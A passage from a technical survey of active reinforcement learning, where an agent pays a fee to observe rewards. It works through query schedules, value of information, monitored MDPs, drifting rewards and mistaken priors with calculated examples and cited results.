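BAMCP++ had to search a much larger tree as the horizon grew. The longest Early Fork has 10 states and 250 steps, but the search ran the same 200,000 simulations as on the smaller tasks. Schulze and Evans think this made it harder to find the best exploration strategies. They also caution against reading too much into First-N's success, because they had tuned $N$ on the random MDPs and all the rewards were 1 or 0, so a similar number of queries suited every action. If some rewards were far noisier than others, no single $N$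 would work well.

BAMCP++ was also at a disadvantage on the forks because the researchers gave it the prior they had built for the random MDPs. Under that prior, every action leads to one of several states at random, but the forks have no randomness. The prior can't fully explain the losses at 50 episodes, since BAMCP++ won at 30 with the same one. The experiment can't separate the prior's effect from that of a poor search, but a run with a prior that fitted the forks would have.

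### Pricing each reward separately

Krueger and colleagues' 2016 experiments took a different approach. For each state-action pair, their agent estimated how much better it would do per episode if it knew that pair's reward. This estimate is the value of information (VOI), and it sets the number of queries:

$$N(s,a) = \frac{k \cdot E \cdot \text{VOI}(s,a)}{c}.$$

$E$ is again the number of episodes left, and $k$ sets how eagerly the agent asks. If knowing a reward is worth 0.01 per episode, then with $E = 4{,}096$, $k = 1$ and a fee of 10, the agent makes about four queries. An unavoidable action has a VOI of zero, so the agent never queries it.

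The researchers compared this with rules that give every state-action pair the same number of queries. Some used a fixed number tuned by hand, and others chose the number by simulating how well the agent would do with it. The tests used the long-Y, a chain of 10 states with a reward only at the end, and a four-by-four grid with rewards along the diagonal. Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with a fee of 1 or 10 per query.

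As the researchers expected, the VOI rules did better on the long-Y because they didn't query the unavoidable states. On the chain, they earned more reward than the rules that chose one number by simulation, but they paid for so many queries that they did worse overall. The grid results were similar. When the fee was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well on the chain.

Agents using the VOI rules also made relatively few of their queries in the early episodes, when answers are most useful. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to how the agent estimated the VOI. It drew one environment from its posterior at the start of each episode, and a reward can be worth knowing on average but not in most of the environments it draws. Suppose a reward matters in one environment out of ten. An estimate from a single draw is then zero nine times out of ten, so the agent typically goes several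 episodes before it first asks. The researchers expected that more draws would make the estimate less noisy and the agent ask earlier. They warn against treating these results as a rigorous evaluation, and the experiments kept the VOI rules' main setting, $k$, at 1 throughout.

### When each case is new

Contextual bandits lie between bandits and MDPs. Each round brings a new case, but the agent's actions don't affect which case comes next.

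The rule that Tucker and colleagues designed for this setting, the ∆ Max Regret heuristic, assumes that rewards depend linearly on a list of features $x$. It keeps a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the agent has observed in each direction of the feature space. If $w(\Sigma)$ is the agent's largest remaining uncertainty in any direction, it queries when

$$(T-t)\,\big[\,w(\Sigma) - w(\Sigma + xx^\top)\,\big] > c.$$

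Suppose there are two unrelated kinds of patient and, leaving out constants, the uncertainty about each kind is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ queries. The agent has queried 99 common patients and no rare ones, so its uncertainty is 0.1 for common patients and 1 for rare ones. Another query on a common patient would leave the largest uncertainty at 1, so the agent doesn't ask. When the first rare patient arrives, a query would reduce the largest uncertainty to about 0.71. With 1,000 patients left, the query's gain under the rule is about 293, so the agent asks, even if it hasn't asked anything for thousands of patients.

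In this example, the formula multiplies the gain by all 1,000 remaining patients, although only one or two of them may be rare, so the agent can pay far too much to learn about unusual cases. If the agent is equally uncertain about both kinds of patient, a query on either leaves the largest uncertainty unchanged, so the formula gives that query no value. An agent that follows the formula exactly therefore needs some initial queries to get started. Agents that look only one query ahead have the same problem in ordinary bandits.

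The rule still did well when Tucker and colleagues tested it on simulated problems with five arms, 10,000 rounds and fees of 1 and 10. It asked more often when rewards were noisier, but not in every round, even when the noise was larger than the rewards.

In the setting of *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the agent can pay to see the reward of any arm, not only the one it chose. A rare patient could then provide a full comparison of the two drugs in one visit. *The Cost of Information* shows that in contextual bandits, as in ordinary ones, even a small fee makes worst-case regret grow faster. It also shows that, up to a threshold, free observations lower the total cost but not the rate at which it grows.

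### When asking takes a journey

So far, the agent has only had to pay to see a reward. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, consider agents that may have to do something first, such as walk to a room with a sensor. They add a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions and costs and determines whether the agent sees its reward. ARL is the simple case in which the agent chooses only whether to ask, the fee is constant and a request always succeeds.

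One test environment is a three-by-three grid with a monitoring button like the one in *Beyond Optimism*. Each step with monitoring on reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, the goal gives 1 and some cells give −10. An agent that still has to learn the rewards should cluster its observations, because once it has reached the button, it can observe several rewards before it turns monitoring off.

Parisi and colleagues tried five versions of Q-learning on this grid and two easier ones. One version treated unseen rewards as zero. It learned to ask only when the reward was positive and walked over the −10 cells unmonitored. Another ignored steps with unseen rewards and never learned to do without monitoring. The only version that found the best policy in all three grids kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each action and used that average whenever the reward was hidden. An agent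 that does this can ask while it learns the rewards and then stop.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) replaced the table of averages with a neural network. Its simulated robot waters plants in a room with more than $10^{18}$ possible states, so it can't ask about each one. The robot loses 0.2 reward for each step it asks to be monitored, and it quickly learned to stop asking. The network had learned the value of watering a plant in general, so the robot didn't need to ask again in each new arrangement of the room.

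The same ability caused trouble in a variant where the robot saw its rewards in only one half of the room. The researchers put cacti in the other half, and the robot lost 1 point each time it watered one. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although the two looked different to it. When the researchers instead trained 500 reward models and optimised for the more pessimistic ones, the robot watered unfamiliar plants up to five times less often.

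*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* presents an algorithm that reserves some episodes for looking for unseen rewards. The proof that it works puts all these episodes at the start, much like the bandit schedule. In practice, the researchers spread them out, so that their number grows with the logarithm of the total, because the proof requires a target accuracy in advance and they wanted an agent that keeps improving without one. The practical version did better than the previous best method on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about as well on the other five. The tests didn't include a version with all these episodes at the start, so they don't show which order is better.

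### Early by visits, not by the clock

The bandit argument still applies to a single decision if the agent counts visits to that decision instead of episodes. Suppose an agent that knows its environment has 100 episodes and reaches a two-way fork by chance in one episode out of ten. With the usual prior and fee, a query at the fork gains 0.125 on each later visit for a fee of 0.5, so it is worthwhile if the agent expects more than four later visits. The agent should query on its first visit if that comes before episode 60, and otherwise not at all. On average, the first visit comes at episode 10. With many such forks, the agent's queries are spread over the first half of the run or more, although it makes each query on its first visit to that fork.

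*Which Rewards Matter?* looked for the most useful states to label in a fixed dataset, where the order of queries doesn't arise. The best choices included states along the optimal route and states that help an agent recover after going off course. An agent that learns as it goes would normally reach those recovery states only after a mistake or an accident. If its first accident comes in episode 30, that may be the earliest it can query them.

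## What goes wrong if the rewards change after the agent stops?

The agent keeps repeating an action that may no longer be the best one, and it sees nothing that could tell it so.

The case for asking first and then stopping assumes stationarity, meaning that the reward distributions don't change. Under this assumption, an observation stays useful until the horizon, so one made at pull 1 can still increase the agent's reward at pull 10,000. The proof by Schur and colleagues also relies on stationarity, because it moves queried pulls to the start without changing what they reveal.

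### An arm that drifts

The numbers in this example are calculated, not taken from an experiment. One arm is known to give a reward of 0.5 on every pull. A second arm starts with a value of 1 or 0, with equal chance, and gives that reward on every pull until its value resets. Before each pull there is a 5% chance of a reset, which draws a new value in the same way. The agent can't see resets. It has 100 pulls, and each query subtracts 1 from its total reward.

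An agent that assumes the rewards won't change queries the second arm once. If it sees a 1, it stays with that arm, and if it sees a 0, it switches to the known arm. It expects 0.75 from each of the other 99 pulls, which is 0.25 more than it would expect without the query. After the fee of 1, it expects to gain 24.75 − 1 = 23.75.

In fact, the chance that the arm has not reset $k$ pulls after the query is $0.95^k$. Once it has reset, the old result says nothing about its value. The real gain is

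$$0.25\sum_{k=1}^{99} 0.95^k - 1 \approx 4.72 - 1 = 3.72.$$

A longer horizon adds little to the value of an observation. Even over infinitely many pulls, the sum is only 0.25 × 0.95/0.05 = 4.75, so no single observation is worth more than that before its fee. With 10,000 pulls, the agent that assumes no change expects to gain 2,498.75 after the fee and actually gains 3.75. If the rewards never changed, a long enough horizon would justify any fee, but with this arm, an agent facing a fee of 5 should never ask, however many pulls it has left.

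Suppose the agent queries the second arm every 20 pulls, at pulls 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81, and follows the latest result in between. Each query adds about 2.96 in reward over the next 19 pulls, so after a fee of 1 per query, the five queries gain about 9.8. Schedules that query only at the start gain at most 3.7, because a second query immediately after the first adds at most 0.24 in reward, which is less than its fee.

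That second query becomes more valuable if the agent waits. If the first result was a 1 and the agent asks only once more, the query is worth 0.24 at pull 2 and about 3.0 at pull 21, although 19 fewer pulls remain. Krueger and colleagues argued that with stationary rewards, skipping a query only shortens the horizon. Here the agent also knows less after each pull it doesn't query, and for a while this matters more than the shorter horizon.

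The rearrangement in Schur and colleagues' proof fails on this arm too. It takes the schedule that asks every 20 pulls and moves the five queries to pulls 1 to 5. There is an 81% chance that the arm doesn't reset between those pulls, so the agent usually pays five times to see the same value. It then commits to one arm for 95 pulls, while the information goes out of date.

| Schedule over 100 pulls | Expected gain over never asking |
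|---|---|
| One query at pull 1, if the arm never changed | 23.75 |
| One query at pull 1, with the arm drifting | 3.7 |
| A query every 20 pulls | 9.8 |
| The same five queries, rearranged to pulls 1–5 | −0.7 |

With stationary rewards, the last two rows would be equal. Here the rearranged schedule does worse than never asking.

### An agent that knows about the drift

If an agent's prior includes the resets, asking again is Bayes-optimal. Over a long run of this example, the best plan is to query again 17 pulls after seeing a 1 and 20 pulls after seeing a 0. The agent waits longer after a 0 because querying then means leaving the known arm for one that looks worse, which loses some reward on top of the fee. Querying every 20 pulls does nearly as well.

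Arms like these are called restless bandits because they keep changing whether or not the agent pulls them. In *Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2026), an arm's state is hidden until the agent pulls the arm, which reveals the state exactly. When there are two possible states, as in the example, this is called a collapsing bandit. The problem is much harder with more states, because a single probability no longer describes what the agent believes.

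Rewards can also drift gradually. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) models each arm's average reward as a random walk whose steps have variance $v$, and each observation as that average plus noise of variance $s$. While the agent doesn't observe an arm, its estimate stays the same, but the estimate's variance grows by $v$ at every step. Suppose $v$ is 0.01, $s$ is 1 and the estimate's variance is 0.1. If the agent observes the arm at the next pull, the new result gets a weight of about 0.10 in the updated estimate, and the old estimate gets the rest. If it first goes 100 pulls without observing the arm, the new result gets a weight of about 0.53.

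Dance and Silander (2017), in *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems*, gave the first proof that an agent should pay to observe such a random walk whenever the variance of its estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. The variance rises between observations until it crosses the threshold, so the agent keeps asking for as long as the process runs, unless the fee is so high that the threshold is never reached. In this model the variance doesn't depend on what the observations show, so the agent could schedule every observation in advance. The work grew out of measuring street parking occupancy with a limited number of portable cameras that could be moved between streets.

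Dance and Silander's agent minimises its uncertainty plus its fees, whereas for a bandit agent uncertainty matters only when it could lead to the wrong choice. A bandit agent has no reason to observe an arm again if the arm is almost certainly bad, even if it is very unsure how bad. The theorem supports asking again at intervals, but its threshold for doing so would be wrong for a bandit.

### An agent that assumes nothing changes

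The agent that queries once is also Bayes-optimal, but for a prior that rules out the resets. It loses most of the gain it expected and gets no evidence that anything is wrong, because every unqueried pull returns the same blank whether the reward is 1 or 0.

If an agent that had settled on the second arm saw every reward automatically, it would see a 0 after about 40 pulls on average. The agent believes this is impossible, so someone could at least notice the contradiction. Seeing every reward wouldn't help if the first result had been a 0, because the agent would be pulling the known arm and learning nothing about the other. An agent that has stopped asking to see rewards gets no warning in either case.

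When rewards are fixed, more queries at the start can help an agent with a poor prior, but in this example they would only make it more certain of a value that will probably reset within 20 pulls. A system that receives human ratings only at the start of training would have the same problem if the raters' standards changed later.

Even a small chance that the rewards change can alter the best plan. Suppose an agent has 10,000 pulls, saw a 1 at pull 1, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the arm resets in the way described above. If the arm does reset, a second query at pull 51 has about a 46% chance of showing a 0, which would prove that the arm changes. The agent could then query about every 20 pulls and gain roughly 970 over the rest of the run. The second query is therefore worth about 0.01 × 0.46 × 970, or 4.5, which is more than its fee of 1. An agent that assigns resets zero probability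 would never make that query, however long the run.

### When the cases change but the rewards do not

Using queries early can also fail when rewards are fixed, if the agent can't predict which cases it will face. Efroni and colleagues study this with a budget $B(t)$, the total number of queries the agent may make by round $t$. The budget can grow during the run, and unused queries carry over.

The first method analysed is greedy and queries whenever the budget allows. When it queries, it runs an ordinary bandit algorithm. Otherwise, it picks one of that algorithm's earlier policies at random and follows it. If the cases arrive at random and the budget doesn't depend on what happens, this method does as well as any method can, up to logarithmic factors. With $A$ arms, its regret is at most of order $\sum_t \sqrt{A/B(t)}$.

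The greedy method fails if someone can choose the cases in response to the budget. Efroni and colleagues give an example with two kinds of case and two arms, where the budget grows by one query in about half the rounds. An opponent sends a case of the first kind whenever the budget grows and one of the second kind otherwise. The greedy agent uses each query as soon as it gets it, so it only queries the first kind and learns nothing about the second, which makes up half the rounds. If one arm always gives 1 for the second kind and the other always gives 0, the agent can only guess, so its regret can be a quarter of the number of rounds. This regret is linear, so the average loss per round never shrinks.

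The same thing happens if the cases arrive at random and the opponent controls when the budget grows. In an MDP, the starting state of each episode corresponds to the case. It can also happen without an opponent. Suppose a hospital pays for one evaluation each weekday, and emergency patients arrive only at weekends. A doctor who uses each evaluation on the day it becomes available will never learn which drug works for emergencies.

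In Efroni and colleagues' solution, confidence-budget matching, the agent queries only if its confidence interval for the action it has chosen is wider than a constant times $1/\sqrt{B(t)}$, where $B(t)$ is the budget. In an ordinary bandit, the interval shrinks as one over the square root of the number of queries, so the agent queries an arm only while that arm has had fewer than about $B(t)/A$ queries. This reserves an equal share of the budget for each arm.

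The example with two kinds of case has four combinations of case and arm. Leaving out constants, the agent may spend a quarter of its budget on each. When the budget reaches 100, it stops querying any combination that has had 25 queries, so it still has queries left when the second kind of case arrives. Efroni and colleagues prove that its regret in this example grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T$, and they obtain similar guarantees for MDPs.

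This rule spreads queries over cases, but it would not protect the agent from drifting rewards. Its confidence interval depends on how many queries an arm has had, not on how old they are. With a fixed budget, the agent never queries an arm again once that arm has used up its share, even if its reward has since changed. If the budget keeps growing, the agent returns to the arm but averages old and new results, so after 100 results of 1, it would take 100 results of 0 to bring the estimate down to 0.5. Efroni and colleagues leave open what an agent can achieve if an opponent chooses the rewards as well.

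### When the rewards change and queries are limited

In *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Li and Li (2025) study an agent with a fixed budget of $B$ queries and rewards that change during the run. They measure dynamic regret, which compares the agent with whichever arm is best at each pull. The total change, $V$, is the sum over the run of the largest shift in any arm's average reward from one pull to the next.

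They prove that with $K$ arms, no algorithm can guarantee dynamic regret that grows more slowly than

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,V^{1/3}\,T}{B^{1/3}}.$$

With stationary rewards, the corresponding bound is $\sqrt{K}\,T/\sqrt{B}$. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many queries if rewards are stationary and eight times as many if they change. The proof for changing rewards uses a bandit whose best arm can change between stretches of the run. An agent that uses all its queries in the first few stretches has to guess in the rest, and one that spreads them too thinly can't identify the best arm in any stretch.

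Their algorithm, HyQue, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors without knowing $V$. It divides the run into blocks and, within each block, starts copies of a standard bandit algorithm that cover periods of different lengths. Short copies detect sudden changes and long ones detect slow changes. Each copy begins with a batch of queries, then chooses arms in the same proportions without querying. If the new rewards differ too much from the algorithm's predictions, it restarts.

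HyQue also adds queries when it falls too far behind an even pace, which is one query every five pulls for 10,000 pulls and a budget of 2,000. It is very unlikely to go more than $T/\sqrt{B}$ pulls without a query, or about 224 in this case. A change that comes and goes between two queries can still go undetected, and Li and Li bound the loss from such changes separately, as "drift regret".

Their model has a budget instead of a fee, but their lower bound can be used to estimate the effect of a fee. Suppose each query costs $c$ and the agent fixes $B$ in advance. It pays $cB$ in fees, and its other losses are at least of order $T/B^{1/3}$ for a fixed number of arms and a fixed $V$. The total is smallest when $B$ is of order $T^{3/4}$, and this minimum also grows as $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for stationary rewards. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 464 for 10,000 pulls.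 HyQue's guarantee narrowly excludes this case, because it requires a budget that grows faster than $T^{3/4}$.

Baudry and colleagues charge a fee per observation, and their algorithms cover both fixed and changing rewards. The algorithms have no stopping point, and in every round they set a probability of observing each arm, separately from the probability of playing it. If rewards are fixed, the agent becomes confident enough to buy feedback only rarely, and its regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\log T$. If an opponent has chosen the sequence of rewards in advance, the agent must keep buying feedback, and its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$.

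That rate is slower than $T^{3/4}$ because Baudry and colleagues use an easier benchmark, the best single policy for the whole run. In the example with the drifting arm, both arms have a long-run average reward of 0.5. Over 10,000 pulls, an agent that never asks and always pulls the known arm falls only about 125 short of the best single arm, on average. It falls 2,500 short of an agent that always pulls whichever arm is better at the time.

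## What goes wrong if the agent's prior is mistaken?

An agent with a mistaken prior makes the wrong number of queries, often none, and may then repeat the worse arm until the horizon. Making its queries first is still as good as any other schedule.

An agent that ends up on the worse arm may have had a sound prior and unlucky results, or its prior may have given the truth too little probability, or none. These cases look the same from outside because in each the agent keeps choosing one arm without observing its rewards. Extra queries would help more in some of these cases than in others.

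### A sound prior and an unlucky result

In the 2018 bandit from Schulze and Evans, the optimal number of queries for 15 pulls is one. The better arm gives a 0, and the worse arm a 1, 20% of the time, so that one query leaves the agent on the worse arm equally often. The agent then loses 0.6 on each of the other 14 pulls, or 8.4 in expected reward, while pulling the better arm all 15 times would earn only 12.

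The agent's plan allows for the possibility of settling on the worse arm. Averaged over the bandits its prior allows, this happens about 30% of the time after a single query. More queries would lower that figure, but with a horizon of 15 pulls, their cost would exceed the reward they gained. With a longer horizon, the agent queries more and makes fewer mistakes, but the chance of a mistake never reaches zero.

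Economists call this incomplete learning, and the standard early reference is Rothschild (1974), *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. Rothschild studied whether a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product, and who follows the best possible pricing policy, is certain to learn the demand eventually. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, report that he found this is not certain, in general, for a seller with a finite set of prices. They credit McLennan (1984) with showing that learning can also be incomplete when the seller may choose any price in a range. These sellers discount the future, so information has limited value to them even if they go on selling forever.

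Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a seller stops learning even though it sees for free whether each customer buys. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ or $0.8 - 0.3p$, and the seller doesn't know which formula is right. The best price is 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale, so the customer's decision isn't evidence for either one.

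Suppose the seller starts out undecided and always charges the price that looks best for the next customer. If the second formula is true, the seller's probability for it rises towards 2/3 but never passes it. At 2/3, the best-looking price is exactly 1. If the first formula is true, the seller gets stuck at the same point half the time. The seller then loses 6% to 8% of the possible profit on every later customer. In simulations, the average loss over 500 customers was about what a fully informed seller would earn from 27 of them.

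In active reinforcement learning, a pull without a query is like the seller charging a price of 1, because the agent learns nothing about the reward. The agent can therefore get stuck even without two formulas that happen to make the same prediction. The seller had a sound prior, since one of the two formulas was true, but looked only one customer ahead. The bandit agent plans perfectly and can still end up on the wrong arm, because a policy with the highest expected return can do badly in a particular run.

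### A prior that is too confident

Take the arms from the drifting example, without the resets. One arm is known to give 0.5, and the other always gives 1 or always gives 0. The fee is 1 and there are 100 pulls. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that the second arm is the good kind. A query at pull 1 settles the question, and the expected return is

$$q - 1 + 99\big(q + 0.5(1-q)\big) = 48.5 + 50.5\,q.$$

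Without a query, the agent expects 50 from the known arm or $100q$ from the other, so querying is worthwhile only if $q$ is between about 0.03 and 0.98.

An agent with $q = 0.02$ never asks, so it pulls the known arm 100 times and earns 50. If the other arm is good, the agent could have earned 100, or 99 after paying for one query. An agent with $q = 0.99$ never asks either. If the arm is bad, it earns nothing in 100 pulls, while the known arm would have earned it 50. Neither agent observes any rewards, so neither can discover that its prior was wrong.

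If arms like this one really are good one time in 50, the agent with $q = 0.02$ is right not to ask, and its loss of 50 in the rare run where the arm is good is bad luck, like the unlucky 0 in the 2018 bandit. If half of them are good, its prior is mistaken and it loses 23.75 on average. Someone could find out which is true by checking many such arms and counting the good ones, but the agent has no reason to make those queries.

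A small error in the prior does limited damage. If the right figure is 0.05 and the agent uses 0.02, it loses about 1 on average. Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016) prove a similar result in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* for programs that choose which examples from a fixed pool a person should label. For many common methods, the loss from using a wrong prior is at most a constant times its distance from the true prior. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two priors assign, and can be as large as 2.

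For one of those methods the guarantee is

$$\text{performance} \;\ge\; 0.63 \times \text{best possible} \;-\; 3.26 \times \text{distance},$$

where performance is on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the distance is above about 0.19, the guarantee promises nothing. In the example with two arms, the priors 0.02 and 0.5 are 0.96 apart. The constant there also grows with the horizon, because each extra pull adds to what a wrong choice can lose.

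A long horizon also helps. With $T$ pulls, the agent asks if $q$ is between $3/(T+1)$ and $1 - 2/(T-1)$, so at 10,000 pulls it doesn't ask only if $q$ is below 0.0003 or above 0.9998. If $q$ is exactly 0 or 1, the agent never asks, however long the horizon.

Noisy rewards make overconfidence much harder to correct. Suppose the known arm still gives 0.5, but the other gives 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent's prior for that probability is Beta(1, 9). An agent that started out treating every success rate as equally likely would hold this belief after seeing only eight 0s in a row. Under this prior, perfect knowledge of the arm would add only about 0.0001 to the expected reward per pull, so with a fee of 1 the agent never asks if the horizon is 10,240 pulls or fewer. If the arm's real success rate is 0.8, the agent loses 0.3 per pull on average, or 3,000 over 10,000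 pulls.

A prior can also be too optimistic, and then the agent pays for observations it doesn't need. In the MDP experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the agent's prior for every reward was a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which they describe as somewhat optimistic. They think this optimism and the difficulty of the task probably explain why an agent that never asked did so well on their chain when the fee was high.

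When one query is enough to settle the question, a prior that is too low can lose the agent far more than one that is too high. An agent whose prior is 0.5 when it should be 0.02 makes a query it shouldn't, and loses 0.49 on average. If its prior is 0.02 when it should be 0.5, it skips a query it should make, and loses 23.75 on average.

### A prior that leaves out the truth

An agent that gives the truth a probability of 0 can't learn it from any number of observations. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, study a seller with this problem. The seller can charge a low, middle or high price, and has two theories about profit. Both are wrong. In normalised units, the average profits are:

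| | Low price | Middle price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory that the low price is best | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Theory that the high price is best | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual profit | −1.3 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

When the seller charges the high price, the actual average of −1.3 is closer to −3 than to 1, so the results support the theory that the low price is best. The seller switches to the low price, and the results then support the other theory. The middle price gives no evidence, since both theories predict 0 for it.

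A myopic seller, who cares only about the next moment's profit, charges the middle price whenever both theories have a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. The evidence moves the probabilities into that range, where they stop changing, and the seller charges the middle price forever. A patient seller keeps switching between the two extreme prices, because under each theory one of them would earn 1 forever, and it always seems worthwhile to find out which. This cycling occurs when the discount rate is below $6/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in profits, so the seller must be more patient to cycle when profits are noisier.

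The patient seller also earns less, averaging −1.3 by switching between extreme prices. The myopic seller gets −0.3, the most that any of the three prices yields. If one of the theories had been true, a patient enough seller would have found the best price with certainty.

Fudenberg and colleagues argue that the seller may not notice the mistake. Random noise could produce any sequence of profits, so the cycle never strictly contradicts the seller's theories, however unlikely it is under them. They add that their analysis can also be read as a prediction of what happens before the seller runs a test and rejects both theories.

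The seller sees every payoff for free, so learning costs only the profit lost by charging a worse price. But an agent that pays to observe rewards gets no more results to test its theories against once it stops asking. While it is still asking, it pays a fee for each inconclusive answer, so a wrong theory can make it ask too much as well as too little.

Fudenberg and colleagues also analyse a choice between a safe option and a risky one that the agent thinks has either a high or a low average payoff. If the risky option's true average is closer to the low figure, the agent eventually switches to the safe option for good, with probability 1, even if the risky option is better. For example, an agent that thinks the risky option averages either 2 or 0 will abandon it for a safe option that gives 0.5 when the risky option's true average is 0.8.

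An agent with a mistaken prior can stop querying and settle on the worse arm. Suppose the known arm gives 0.3 per pull and the other arm gives 1 or 0. The agent is sure that the other arm's success rate is either 80% or 20%, with equal chances, but the real rate is 45%. The agent queries until it is 99% sure which of the two rates is right, which requires four more 1s than 0s or the reverse. If the rate were really 80%, this would take about seven queries on average. At 45% it takes about 15, and 69% of the time the agent concludes that the rate is 20% and goes back to the known arm, which is worse.

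Demanding more certainty makes matters worse. An agent that keeps asking until the odds are a million to one makes about 76 queries on average and reaches the wrong conclusion 88% of the time. More queries make a wrong choice less likely when the prior is sound or merely too confident, but here they make it more likely because the evidence favours 20% over 80%.

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend the theory to more than two models. In the long run, the agent's beliefs concentrate on whichever of its models best fit what it has seen, which depends on how often it has taken each action. Some of their examples are ordinary mistakes, such as a firm estimating demand for its product without accounting for competitors' prices. When rewards are costly to observe, the agent learns only from the actions it queries, so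 it can keep believing a wrong model for a long time because it never queried the action that would have revealed the error.

### Choosing questions with the wrong model

A wrong model can also lead an agent to choose worse questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this with simulated people who answered questions such as which of two patients should get a kidney. Software learned each person's preferences from up to 50 answers. It picked questions either at random or by one of two active methods, which look for the question expected to be most informative. The software always assumed that people add up a weighted score for each patient.

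Some simulated people instead followed simple if-then rules. For these people, the active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, when each patient had only a few features. With many features, one active method was slightly more accurate after 30 questions. When people mostly used weighted scores but let a few pairs of features interact, active questions kept their advantage. The advantage shrank as people relied on more information that the software didn't have.

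Active methods usually lost their advantage in these tests but did little harm. The software had a fixed number of queries and no penalty for using them, so the study doesn't show whether a wrong model makes an agent stop too early. It does suggest that an agent with a poor model may gain little by choosing its queries carefully instead of at random. The fork experiments may have had the same problem, since BAMCP++ planned with a prior built for different problems.

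### What the remedies cost

A wider prior can correct overconfidence with little loss of reward. Suppose the agent with $q = 0.02$ puts a 5% weight on the possibility that the arm's chances are even. Its probability rises to 0.044, which is enough to make it ask at 100 pulls. On average, it loses 0.49 if its original figure was right and gains 23.75 if the chances were even. Cuong and colleagues recommend a version of this that averages several plausible priors. They prove that common methods still do reasonably well if one of those priors is the true one, and the approach worked well in their experiments.

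The more things a wider prior makes the agent unsure about, the more extra queries the agent needs. In an extreme case that Cuong and colleagues mention, the correct prior gives the answer with certainty and no labels are needed, while a prior that allows for every possibility may require a label for every example in the pool. A wider prior also has to include the truth. This is easy for a single arm that gives 1 or 0, because a Beta prior covers every success rate, and the agent that allowed only 80% or 20% could have used one. Including the truth is much harder for a whole demand curve or an MDP.

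Another option is to make the agent query each arm a minimum number of times, whatever it believes. In the example with the certain arm, one forced query loses the agent at most 1.5 in fees and forgone reward. With noisy arms, a few queries may not be enough to change which arm the agent thinks is better. If the agent with the Beta(1, 9) prior makes ten forced queries and sees eight 1s, it estimates the arm at 0.45, still below the known arm's 0.5. But it is now uncertain enough that, with thousands of pulls left, it would choose to keep querying. If its prior was right, the ten queries lose it about 14 in fees and forgone reward. That is trivial if 3,000 is at stake, but not if there are only 100 pulls and the most it can lose is about 30.

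Harrison and colleagues make their seller experiment only when learning is about to stall. If the seller's probability comes close to the value at which the middle price looks best, the seller charges a test price instead. Over 2,000 customers, the loss was about what a fully informed seller earns from four customers with the best settings, and from up to 27 with poor ones, which is still far better than never experimenting. The rule doesn't carry over directly to paid queries, because an agent that stops asking has stopped learning by design. A rule that made it ask again whenever learning stalled would keep it paying until the horizon.

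The third approach uses no prior. The guarantees that Tucker and colleagues and Schur and colleagues prove for their stopping rules hold for each bandit separately, so they don't depend on a belief that could be wrong. *The Cost of Information* gives a near-optimal algorithm even for settings in which an adversary chooses the rewards. But a rule that assumes so little needs many queries. With one known and one unknown arm and an error setting of 0.5, the rule by Tucker and colleagues needs 48 queries over 100 pulls to establish that an arm that always gives 1 is better than one that gives 0.5, and 85 queries over 10,000 pulls.

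The table compares the three approaches on the arm that always gives 1 or always gives 0. The confident agent assigns a probability of 0.0001 to the arm being good, so it never asks at either horizon.

| Return after fees | 100 pulls, good arm | 100 pulls, bad arm | 10,000 pulls, good arm | 10,000 pulls, bad arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agent, no queries | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| One forced query | 99 | 48.5 | 9,999 | 4,998.5 |
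| Rule without a prior | 52 | −22 | 9,915 | 4,872.5 |

At 100 pulls, the rule without a prior does worse than not asking unless the arm is almost certain to be good. At 10,000 pulls, it gives up at most about 130 to avoid a possible loss of 5,000, which is worthwhile for anyone who doesn't trust the agent's prior.

The forced query seems to lose the agent very little reward because the agent is right that the arm always gives the same reward. If the arm instead gave a 1 on 60% of pulls, the agent would have a 40% chance of seeing a 0 on its only query. It would then become certain that the arm always gives 0 and return to the known arm for good. The rule without a prior would need far more than 85 queries to tell 0.6 from 0.5, but it wouldn't become certain after one.

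## What does an early stop mean for the people who supply the rewards?

Once the agent stops asking, its supervisors get no further judgements of its actions, so its later mistakes go unrecorded unless someone else checks.

Suppose the agent in the medical trial buys 40 evaluations from doctors and then gives its chosen drug to 9,960 more patients. If the agent uses Worth-it-Width, which observes the two leading arms about equally often, around half of the outcomes the doctors judged come from a drug it no longer uses. Their record stays at those 40 outcomes whether the chosen drug is better, worse, or stopped working at patient 5,000.

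If the supervisors share a Bayes-optimal agent's prior, face the same fee and agree that rewards won't change, they have no reason to keep checking after it stops, because it has already worked out that another answer isn't worth the fee. They should pay for extra checks if they disagree with one of those assumptions or have another use for the answers. The agent values an answer only for its own later choices, but a hospital might also want the outcomes for a licence application. If each outcome costs £5,000 to collect and is worth £2,000 to the application, the agent's fee should be £3,000.

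### What the designer controls by setting the fee

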